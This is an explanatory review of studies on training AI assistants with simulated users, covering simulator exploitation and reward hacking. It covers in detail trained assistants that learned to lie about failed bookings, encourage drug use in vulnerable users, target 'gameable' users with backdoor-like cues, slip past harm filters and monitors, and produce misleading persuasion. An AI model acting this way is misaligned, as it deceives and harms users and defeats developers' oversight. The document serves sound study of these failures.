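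Suh and colleagues also compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with role-play and real openings across conversations of different lengths. When the role-playing simulator was the test user, the gap between their scores stayed about the same at every length. When the fine-tuned simulator was the test user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the role-play-trained one declined faster. This is consistent with an assistant's difficulties with an unfamiliar user building up over several turns. But the short and long conversations were different conversations, and the longer ones may also have involved harder requests.

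People also tended to prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator more strongly as the conversation went on, but the estimates for individual turns were too uncertain to show this reliably.

Suh and colleagues propose cross-simulator evaluation as a practical substitute for a human study. In their experiment, it ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did. But it showed a gain of 12 points for the role-play-trained assistant, although people saw no clear improvement. A developer could use it to reject a bad training simulator, but would still need a human study to find out whether the assistant had improved.

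### Did the assistant exploit its simulated user?

Suh and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning that the situations the assistant met in use differed from those it was trained on. Role-playing users sent cooperative, well-organised messages, while real people were less predictable. This difference could explain the result even if the assistant never learned a trick that works only on the simulator. The researchers also suspect that the assistant optimised for a narrow set of simulator-specific behaviours, but they don't show that any particular behaviour fails with people.

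The assistant gained 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator, even though it had trained with a role-playing one. This is evidence that it hadn't only learned to exploit the role-playing simulator's quirks, which should have helped little with a different kind of simulator. Much of what it learned was useful with both, at least according to the judges.

The judges may be part of the problem. The scores in the cross-simulator table came from the same kind of judging as the training reward, with the same scoring guide. An assistant that had learned to score well with those judges would keep its advantage when the simulated user changed, but might lose it when people did the judging. On WildBench, where three other models judged the replies, the share of requirements the same assistant met was only 2.5 points higher than the original's. Participants described complete but stiff drafts, which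 the training judges may have rated more highly than people did.

Both trained assistants had trained with the same judges, so the judges can't be why people preferred one to the other. The difference must have come from the simulator or its opening messages. The tasks also differed, with goals from WildChat in the cross-simulator evaluation and three kinds of writing in the human study. Human ratings of the simulated conversations would help separate these explanations.

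The experiment therefore shows failed transfer more clearly than exploitation. Its design also prevented one form of exploitation, because the simulated users gave no ratings and the assistant couldn't raise its reward simply by getting their approval. Some developers have the simulated user both talk to the assistant and rate it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained on rewards from the simulated user reached higher satisfaction rates than assistants trained on an outside judge's rewards, with much less computation. This method adds a risk, since the assistant can exploit errors in the simulated user's ratings as well as in its messages.

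An assistant can still exploit a simulator fine-tuned on human messages, because training can lead the assistant into conversations unlike those in the logs, as Suh and colleagues acknowledge. Their fine-tuned simulator also sometimes repeated its previous message. To correct this, their program detected the repetition and had the simulator generate another message, with slightly more randomness on each attempt.

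### A predictable customer

An experiment with an objective reward can rule out a misled judge as the source of an agent's gains. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on tasks in which a program compares the database with the correct final version. The agent earns reward when its actions bring the database closer to that version and loses some when it breaks a rule. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, played the customer.

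A polite reply doesn't affect the program's check of whether a refund went through, but the agent may still gain from a simulated customer who always reacts the same way. Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. For example, an agent might find a way of asking that reliably gets extra hints from the customer. The hints would help it make the correct change, so the reward would be accurate even though the method might not work on a person.

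To study this, they varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. Suppose the model gives one next word a probability of 60% and another 40%. At a temperature of 1.0 it chooses them in those proportions, but at 0.1 it chooses the first about 98% of the time. A customer simulated at 0.1 will therefore respond nearly the same way whenever the agent repeats an approach.

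The agent trained with the simulated customer at 0.1 earned more reward, and sooner, than the agent trained with the customer at 1.0. But the first agent's performance then fell on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, while the second agent's did not. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had overfitted to its simulated customer.

This is closer to direct evidence of exploitation than the Berkeley result, because the reward didn't depend on anyone's opinion and the simulated customers differed only in how predictable they were. The fall on the benchmark is stronger evidence than the high training reward, which could simply reflect that predictable customers are easier to serve. But reward and performance curves don't show what the agent was doing. It might have learned to extract hints, or just become worse at handling wording it no longer encountered.

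In the paper's main results, DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customers in both training and the benchmark. The larger agent completed 79.5% of the benchmark's tasks, up from 40.7% for the model it started from. Some of that gain could depend on the agent's familiarity with how DeepSeek-V3.2 behaves as a customer. GPT-5 scored 80.0% in the same table, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

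### Simulator collapse

Raising the temperature to 1.0 is a limited remedy because it only restores the variety that the model already has. If a simulator gives one reaction a probability of 99%, it will still produce that reaction about 99 times out of 100. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* that this kind of mode collapse is why training with a single simulator fails to generalise. In their account, the assistant overfits to a narrow strategy that exploits the simulator's most common reaction, and this strategy transfers poorly to other simulators and to real users. They call this simulator collapse and support the argument with a formal analysis and experiments.

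Suppose an assistant asks people to give to charity. Of the people it will talk to, 60% donate if they hear facts about the charity's work, and 40% donate if they hear one person's story. The assistant can give everyone the facts, or it can first ask what matters to them, but then one donor in ten loses patience and doesn't give.

| Strategy | Donations from a simulator that always plays the fact-lover | Donations from people |
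|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the facts | 100% | 60% |
| Ask first, then choose | 90% | 90% |

Training with the collapsed simulator favours the first strategy, although the second is much better with people. A developer who checked the simulated donor's messages one at a time might find nothing wrong, because most people in this example do respond to the facts. The error appears only across many conversations, where the other 40% of people are missing.

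Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, verbalized sampling, the simulator writes several possible replies with a probability for each, and a program draws one. In the charity example, the simulator might list replies from both the donor who wants facts and the one who wants a story, so the assistant would meet each some of the time. This method requires no further training of the simulator.

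The second remedy, co-training, replaces the single fixed simulator with a population of simulators that keep learning alongside the assistant. An assistant that relies on how one simulator tends to react will do badly with the others. Because the simulators also change, a strategy that works early in training may stop working later.

The researchers tested both remedies on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good (in which the assistant tries to persuade someone to donate to charity), τ²-bench, and CooperBench (a test of cooperation). Compared with training on a single simulator, verbalized sampling raised success in held-out tests by up to 9%, and co-training raised it by up to 14%. They report a similar gain in a study with real users. Both remedies also kept the assistant's strategies varied, whereas training with a single simulator had made them less varied.

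This is stronger evidence than *LOGIGEN*'s temperature comparison because it includes a result with people. Verbalized sampling is especially informative because it broadens the simulator's behaviour without changing the underlying model. If this improves results with other users, the original simulator's lack of variety was probably part of the problem. However, the gains are best cases, and they are measured against training with a single simulator, so they don't show how much an assistant improves over one not trained with simulators.

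Exploitation and narrow practice are hard to separate. In the charity example, the assistant exploits a simulator in which facts are certain to work, and it also lacks practice with people who want something else. More varied simulated users help with both problems, but not with an error that all of them share. In 2005, for example, all three simulators would answer four questions at once. A persuasive assistant also counts as successful with real people if more of them agree to donate, even if it treated them unfairly.

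In co-training, an assistant and a population of simulated users may adapt to one another without the assistant becoming better prepared for people. Suh and colleagues point to research on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where agents that trained together could settle on private conventions that confused human partners. An agent trained with a model of human players coordinated better with people.

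### A role-playing simulator that did help people

The most encouraging result for role-playing simulators comes from CollabLLM, a method that Wu, Galley and colleagues introduced in 2025. They asked 201 people to write documents with an ordinary assistant, the same assistant prompted to be proactive, or one trained with simulated users. They reported that the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

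This is surprising given the Berkeley result, because the two studies used similar methods. Suh and colleagues borrowed CollabLLM's role-playing prompt, its scoring guide for the judges, and its protocol for the human study, including the same three kinds of writing. So a role-playing simulator with nearly the same instructions seems to have helped in one study and made no clear difference in the other.

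One possible reason is the difference in rewards. In the Berkeley experiment, the judges scored only how helpful the conversation was. CollabLLM also rewarded the quality of the finished work and penalised long replies, which could explain why people finished sooner. Under that reward, the long, heavily structured replies that some Berkeley participants disliked would earn less. CollabLLM also simulated a few turns ahead to estimate how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation, whereas the Berkeley team gave one score to the whole conversation.

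The assistants also differed in size, with 8 billion parameters in the Llama model that CollabLLM started from and 3 billion in the Berkeley assistant. A more capable assistant may learn to ask better questions and make better suggestions from the same practice, though neither study tested this.

How people gave their opinions could also matter. In CollabLLM's study, each person worked with one assistant and rated it, so the ratings included the effects of its earlier replies. In the Berkeley study, both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had just chosen. If the participant picked a useful question from one assistant, the other received the answer too. This makes it harder for an assistant to gain an advantage by asking good questions, which is a large part of what CollabLLM aims to teach. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won, but the shared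 conversation may have hidden some of the benefit of role-play training.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other. CollabLLM compared its trained assistant with untrained ones and didn't test a fine-tuned simulator, so its assistant might have improved further with more realistic practice. The Berkeley team changed the simulator but kept the same reward, so a better reward might have made role-play training more useful. An experiment that tested both rewards with both simulators, and had people work with one assistant at a time, could show which difference mattered.

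## How does training on simulated feedback produce targeted manipulation?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants using simulated users' approval as the reward. The assistants learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and agree with extreme political views. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the assistants learned to give such replies to those users and to treat the others properly.

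In their November 2024 study, Williams and colleagues trained small models. Most experiments used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and a few used Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers call a user gameable if an assistant can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means.

### Turning ratings into training examples

Companies that run chat assistants collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. Many training methods can't use these ratings directly, because the methods need two replies to the same message and a label saying which is better. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label on a single reply. *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it matched or outperformed methods that need pairs.

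KTO compares the assistant in training with a fixed reference model. *MR-Align* (2025), a later paper that uses KTO to reduce factual errors, defines the implicit reward of a reply *y* to a message *x* as

r(*x*, *y*) = log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

This number, r, is positive when the assistant is more likely than the reference model to give the reply, and about 0.69 when it is twice as likely. Training pushes r above a baseline for replies with a thumbs-up and below it for replies with a thumbs-down. In KTO, a thumbs-up has the same effect whether the user was pleased by a lie or had a problem solved.

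Williams and colleagues repeated this over many rounds. In each round, the assistant held one conversation from each of a new set of starting points, usually 160 per environment. A language model playing the user then rated the replies from 1 to 10. To get a score, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For example, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 gave a score of 7.2.

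The researchers counted the 10 highest-ranked of every 160 conversations as thumbs-up and the 10 lowest-ranked as thumbs-down. They discarded the rest, updated the assistant with KTO and began the next round with the new version. They used this ranking because the models playing users were bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally when asked directly to do so.

Each starting point had only one attempt, whereas the Berkeley study used several, so a conversation could reach the top group either because the reply was good or because that user was easy to please.

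KTO is probably not the cause of the harmful behaviour, because Williams and colleagues got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, with a simpler method that trains only on the highest-rated conversations. Companies have also trained models on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too agreeable, and blamed a new reward signal based on these ratings.

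### What the assistant learned in four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | The user's situation | Who simulated the user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants to carry on | Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated a single reply | To encourage the harmful wish |
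| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails | Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the user's later messages and rated the replies | To hide the failure, often by lying |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the later messages, and GPT-4o-mini rated the replies and predicted whether the user would act | To nudge the user towards acting |
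| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political position | Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated a single reply | To agree strongly, however extreme the position |

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the assistant could game. Before training, the assistant behaved well in most settings, although it sometimes gave poor advice about harmful actions and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme in later ones.

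In therapy talk, the rater's instructions described a user who wanted approval for a harmful plan and hated replies that refused to engage. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

The booking assistant had an equally clear incentive to hide errors. The rater's instructions included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." According to the assistant's instructions, the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. Those instructions also prohibited giving ticket details without a successful search, so inventing a booking broke an explicit rule.

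The trained assistant often invented one anyway. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had failed. It also cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In the action-advice setting, the assistant could earn more reward depending on what the user did after reading its reply. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to take the harmful action, and a random draw decided whether the user took it. Users who did always had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant could therefore earn more reward by leaving the risks out of its first reply, even if the user liked that reply no better. Training greatly increased how often simulated users took the harmful action.

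Williams and colleagues claim only that some minority of people plausibly gives feedback like this, so they tested what happens when gameable users are rare.

### Why a small group is enough

For this test, the researchers used therapy conversations and divided the users into two groups, gameable and ordinary. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the assistant to approve of it, while ordinary users wanted the assistant to tell them not to. Each conversation began with notes about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the assistant and ordinary users as independent.

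Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. To see why, suppose, using invented rewards, that appropriate advice earns 0.8 from ordinary users and 0.3 from gameable ones, while encouraging harmful wishes earns 0.2 from ordinary users and 1.0 from gameable ones. If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, it earns the most by giving ordinary users appropriate advice and encouraging the harmful wishes of gameable ones.

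| Policy | Reward from ordinary users (98%) | Reward from gameable users (2%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proper | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Always harmful | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.216 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.804 |

Targeting gets the highest average reward, but it beats proper conduct by only 0.014, or less than 2%. A developer tracking the average would see what looks like a small, ordinary improvement. Reading conversations might not help much either, because a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no gameable users.

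If *p* is the share of gameable users, targeting them beats proper conduct by 0.7*p*. This advantage shrinks as gameable users become rarer, but it disappears only when there are none. Treating everyone harmfully beats proper conduct only if more than 46% of users are gameable. A low share of gameable users therefore protects only the ordinary users. Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect weakened as the share fell to 2%.

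The method of choosing training examples could also magnify a small group's influence. With 2% of users gameable, a round of 160 conversations would include about three of them. Under the rewards above, harmful replies to those three would take three of the ten thumbs-up places, and proper replies to them would take three of the ten thumbs-down places. The gameable users could therefore supply 30% of the examples of either kind, although real ratings would vary more than these.

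### How the assistant recognises gameable users

An assistant can target only the users it can identify. Let *q* be the probability, given everything in the conversation so far, that this user is gameable. In the example, a harmful reply has the higher expected reward when

1.0*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) > 0.3*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)

which means *q* must be above 0.46. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be more than 42 times as common among them as among ordinary users to justify a harmful reply. A note that the user is gullible easily meets this standard if only gameable users have one.

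Williams and colleagues worried that such notes made the task too easy, so they tried other cues in a population where half the users were gameable.

| Cue | Result |
|---|---|
| No notes, but the user's message makes the type fairly clear | The assistant learned harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility |
| No notes, and the message barely reveals the type | It struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble in two |
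| Identical openings, so only later messages differ | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary ones |
| Notes that differ only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others | It learned harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility |

The favourite-colour result means a cue doesn't have to suggest weakness. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" slowed training, because it made the assistant more careful and so less likely to try harmful replies. Removing sensitive personal details from an assistant's memory would not prevent targeting if some harmless detail also predicted who gives gameable feedback.

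These tests are less informative about cases where gameable users are rare. When half the users are gameable, *q* starts at 0.5, and with the example's rewards a harmful reply already has the higher expected reward before any cue appears. The 75% and 20% figures might therefore be very different if only 2% of users were gameable, and the researchers expect them to depend on that share.

The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here ordinary training on ratings created one. In one test, a trained assistant acting as a therapist strongly advised a user against trying methamphetamine when it had no notes about them. It recommended the drug after the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the therapist and took its words as absolute truth.

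### Why the fixes worked poorly

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety examples into every round of training, using two public collections of good and bad replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell little. The collections contain other kinds of conversation, so an assistant may be able to learn safe replies there and still encourage gameable users in therapy conversations.

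They also had GPT-4o-mini act as a filter that removed harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions:

- a short instruction to flag harmful behaviour by the assistant;
- a long list of principles to check each reply against;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed;
- the short instruction again, but with flagged conversations used as thumbs-down examples instead of thrown away.

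Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and using the harm score and the thumbs-down examples together didn't combine their benefits. Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the much less harmful, borderline ones that got through. Because training favours the highest-rated conversations that pass the filter, it may keep selecting replies just inside the filter's limit and so push the assistant beyond it.

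In the booking and action-advice settings, the filter missed much of the harm. This surprised the researchers because, in the booking setting, the filter could read the failed tool calls that users couldn't see, and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. Training with the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

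Like a penalty on preference shifts, the filter discouraged only the manipulation it could detect. A customer would discover a false claim about a booking at the airport, but one who has decided against the trip may never find out that the tool failed.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

A developer might use standard tests to try to catch such an assistant before release. Williams and colleagues used three. The first measures how much a hint about the user's opinion changes the assistant's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures whether the assistant gives more praise to poems, arguments and mathematical solutions when the user claims to like them or to have written them. The third measures how often the assistant completes unfinished sentences with toxic language.

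Even when every simulated user in training was gameable, the trained assistants often scored about the same on the tests as the original assistant. When only 2% were gameable, the assistant trained on therapy conversations showed no difference from the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved assistants' test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the scores could wrongly conclude that the examples had worked.

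The tests didn't measure the harmful behaviour learned in training. Agreeing with a wrong quiz answer is different from encouraging someone to gamble, and no quiz question includes the notes that set off targeting. The harmful behaviour wasn't confined to the situations used in training, so that can't explain the test results. It carried over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to a different setting. For example, the assistant trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

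A judge model that reads conversations like those in training has a better chance of detecting the manipulation. GPT-4o-mini could recognise the obvious harm in therapy conversations and political questions, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. Only the developer can run this check, because an outside tester doesn't know which users and situations the training included.

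### The assistant's written reasoning

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they reply, and a developer might check that reasoning for signs of manipulation. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable, then asked it to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The assistant had no scratchpad during training, so training had never rewarded or punished what it would write there.

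In one test, the assistant responded twice to the same user, a restaurant owner who was three days off methamphetamine and exhausted at work. When the notes about him described him as open to examining how his addiction affected his family, the assistant planned to warn him about relapse and suggest other ways to cope. When they described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it planned to validate his belief that he needed the drug to keep his job.

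In its scratchpad, the assistant almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct reasons for what they already want to do. They tried to rule out this justification by writing in the notes that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user. Only one of 20 replies advised against the drug, the only time in the analysis that reasoning led the assistant to reject a harmful recommendation.

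The booking assistant's scratchpads show how training changed its plans. In one case, a user wanted to fly to Bali but had said they were worried about monkeys at the temples, and the flight search failed. The original assistant planned to apologise for the error. After training on user feedback, it planned to praise the beaches and not mention the error. After training with the filter, it planned to acknowledge the user's worry and suggest other dates or destinations.

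These examples provide weak evidence about why the assistant behaves as it does. The researchers picked them by reading through outputs, and the therapy instructions told the assistant to keep asking itself for the motive behind each goal, which may have drawn out dramatic motives. Earlier studies also found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. This is a practical problem for developers because a scratchpad that expresses concern for the user can come before very harmful advice.

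### Larger and newer models

Problematic behaviour also increased after training in all three sizes of Gemma-2, including the 27-billion-parameter model, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Llama. The researchers tuned the training less for these models and therefore consider the increases a lower bound. But the reported Gemma results cover only the four basic settings, not the population with 2% gameable users, so the evidence for targeting comes only from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

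Longer conversations are also largely untested. Conversations in the main experiments lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm, which they attribute to their training method. With more turns, an assistant would have more chances to identify a gameable user and gain that user's trust.

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), also trained models on feedback from simulated gameable users. It concludes that safety training can increase or decrease harmful behaviour, depending on the environment's design. Users who wanted encouragement gave lower ratings to replies that hedged or deflected, and higher ratings to replies that asked questions. A separate harmfulness score explained only part of the ratings. An assistant might therefore drop its caution before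 it says anything a harm score would register.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models, some of them much newer, without training them. They first found which of two options each model would recommend to a customer, such as a refund instead of a travel voucher, and then wrote a hidden instruction to promote the other. In each pair of customer messages, one disclosed a vulnerability, such as being very short of money, and the other stated the opposite.

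Fourteen of the models promoted the option they had been told to promote. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of its replies. Twelve models used the customer's distress or money trouble as a reason to take the option. In the nine open-source models, disclosing money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with the opposite statement, and disclosing distress raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little were slightly less likely to be exploited than those who claimed some knowledge.

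An instruction caused the behaviour here, not a reward, so this isn't a replication. But it does suggest that many current models can already turn a personal disclosure into a sales argument, so training on feedback might only have to reward them for doing so. The study also gives another reason to doubt filters. LLM judges that weren't trained for the task identified exploitative replies with an average accuracy of at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors that were trained for it reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training.

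### Deception aimed at a whole audience

An assistant can also learn to deceive when it knows nothing about the individual user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

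For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who chose between them. Each had a different persona, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In one method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to produce the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two versions.

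Each task had 1,024 training items and another 1,024 test items. GPT-4o checked the results for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of texts in which it found each one.

| Problem | Qwen: original | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: original | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
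| Populist campaign language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Invented figures in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Invented figures in posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Nearly all the rates rose, but most of the changes were small in absolute terms. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The largest increase, 189%, was in how often Qwen invented figures in posts, while Llama did so less often. In one post, Qwen changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

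El and Zou's results only partly support the trade-off they describe, in which competitive success comes at the cost of honesty and safety. Qwen made more misleading claims after rejection fine-tuning, although it won only 50.1% of its sales contests against the original model. After text feedback, Llama's posts won 52.4% of their contests and contained fewer invented figures. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback.

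When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, location and income instead of by biography, the models still became more persuasive. Populist language and misleading sales claims increased again, by 19% and 18% on average. But invented figures in campaigns didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The kind of dishonesty that training produces seems to depend partly on how the developer describes the audience.

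Each model in this study wrote one text for its whole audience and learned from the majority's choice. A tactic that worked on only 2% of the audience would rarely change that choice, so training did little to encourage it. The assistant in therapy talk could give each user a different reply, which made even a tiny group worth exploiting. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid raters, whom an assistant usually can't tell apart and so can't target individually.

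El and Zou also had 38 people compare sales pitches from the original Llama model and the one trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than the paper implies. At the rate of misleading claims GPT-4o had found, only one or two of the trained model's pitches for the 49 products tested would have contained one, so the participants' preference probably had little to do with deception.

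## What do these manipulation results show about real users?

The assistants in these experiments learned to please or mislead simulated users, except for the 38 people who compared sales pitches. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues told the rating model what to reward. They wrote in its prompt that a gameable user with an overspending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". A sceptic can object that the assistant learned to encourage overspending because the researchers told the rating model to reward it, and that the experiment shows nothing about real people.

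### How much did the prompts decide?

The prompts gave away more in some settings than in others.

| Setting | What the rater's prompt specified about the user | What training had to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful plan and hates refusals | In a mixed population, which users want approval |
| Political questions | Has a particular ideology and prefers replies that match it | The user's position, from the wording of the question |
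| Booking | Doesn't like errors | That hiding the failure, inventing a booking or casting doubt on the trip avoids a bad rating |
| Action advice | Is emotional and rates replies by feeling | That playing down the risks leads to better ratings later |

The objection is strong for therapy talk and political questions, where the prompt nearly states which reply will score well. It is weaker for booking, because many real customers dislike errors and the rater's prompt didn't ask for lies, so the agent had to learn to lie through training.

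Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. If the tool failed once in 100 bookings, the assistant would have the same incentive to hide the failure but far fewer chances to learn to hide it. In the action-advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which the researchers also call unrealistic.

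The method for deciding whether a simulated user acted on advice also had no basis in human data. GPT-4o-mini rated the likelihood on a five-point scale, and a formula converted the rating into a probability. As published, the formula gives at least a 73% chance of acting even for the lowest rating, so the description probably leaves out a rescaling step. With or without that step, the rate at which simulated users followed harmful advice is not an estimate of how often real people would.

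The researchers also did not include real users. To do so, they would have had to ask people to use and rate each new version of a possibly harmful assistant, which would have been expensive and, for topics such as drug use, hard to justify.

The researchers reply to the sceptic that they were studying what training does when some feedback is bad, not how often people give bad feedback. The prompts didn't determine the result in advance. The assistant started from a model with safety training, and the method explored only by sampling replies at random, so it might never have found the harmful ones. The prompts also didn't specify that the assistant would treat two kinds of user differently, find a way around a filter, or keep its benchmark scores.

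This is a good answer to the objection that the result was built in. But it doesn't show how large the effect would be with real people, because the prompts also fixed how strongly and consistently the gameable simulated users preferred harmful replies. Real ratings are noisier, and most users never rate anything.

### Do such users exist, and can an assistant recognise them?

Williams and colleagues give four reasons why real users might reward harmful replies. People like to have their views confirmed. They often rate a reply before its bad effects appear. They don't see everything the assistant does. And a few may give misleading feedback to make the assistant behave badly.

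Hidden errors and delayed effects can mislead anyone, so an assistant could exploit them without having to find a vulnerable minority. The therapy experiment depends mainly on the wish for approval, which varies much more from person to person.

Press reports suggest that some people are vulnerable to this kind of encouragement. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots urging vulnerable people towards serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot made by Chai. The researchers think Chai's training to increase engagement could have caused the chatbot's behaviour. But a handful of cases isn't enough to establish that the training was responsible, or to estimate how many people are at risk.

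The experiments support, for one small model in therapy conversations, the claim that if some users reward harmful replies and the assistant can tell who they are, training can teach it to target them. A simulation can't show how many real users reward harmful replies, or whether an assistant could identify them from what they write.

Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of users plausibly gives such feedback. This argument addresses the number of such users better than the difficulty of recognising them. In the main experiment, the notes about each user revealed the user's type, but signs of vulnerability in real conversations are less reliable.

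Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and that 60% of them mention having nobody else to talk to, compared with 5% of other users. A user who mentions this has a 20% chance of being gameable. With the invented rewards from the earlier example, a harmful reply has the higher expected reward only when that chance is above 46%, so this cue alone isn't enough. A second, independent sign that is equally informative raises the chance to about 75%, which is enough. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could collect several such signs.

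People also don't divide into two types. The same person may welcome blunt advice about drinking on most days but want permission to drink on a bad night. The assistant would then have to recognise when a user wants permission, rather than which users want it. The user's latest message might be enough for that, as it was in some of the tests without notes.

### When people accepted wrong answers

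The evidence from real people covers sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Persuasion means changing what they believe or do, and it becomes manipulation when it works by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. An assistant can do any of these to everyone, so evidence of one isn't necessarily evidence that it targets particular users.

Williams and colleagues had no real users, so they pointed to a study that appeared at about the same time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model usually learns to imitate people's ratings, and the assistant trains on the reward model's scores.

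One model in the study answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one using a reward model based on ratings of such arguments and the other using a reward model based on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where people compare models' replies. Another model wrote programs. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

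| Task | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

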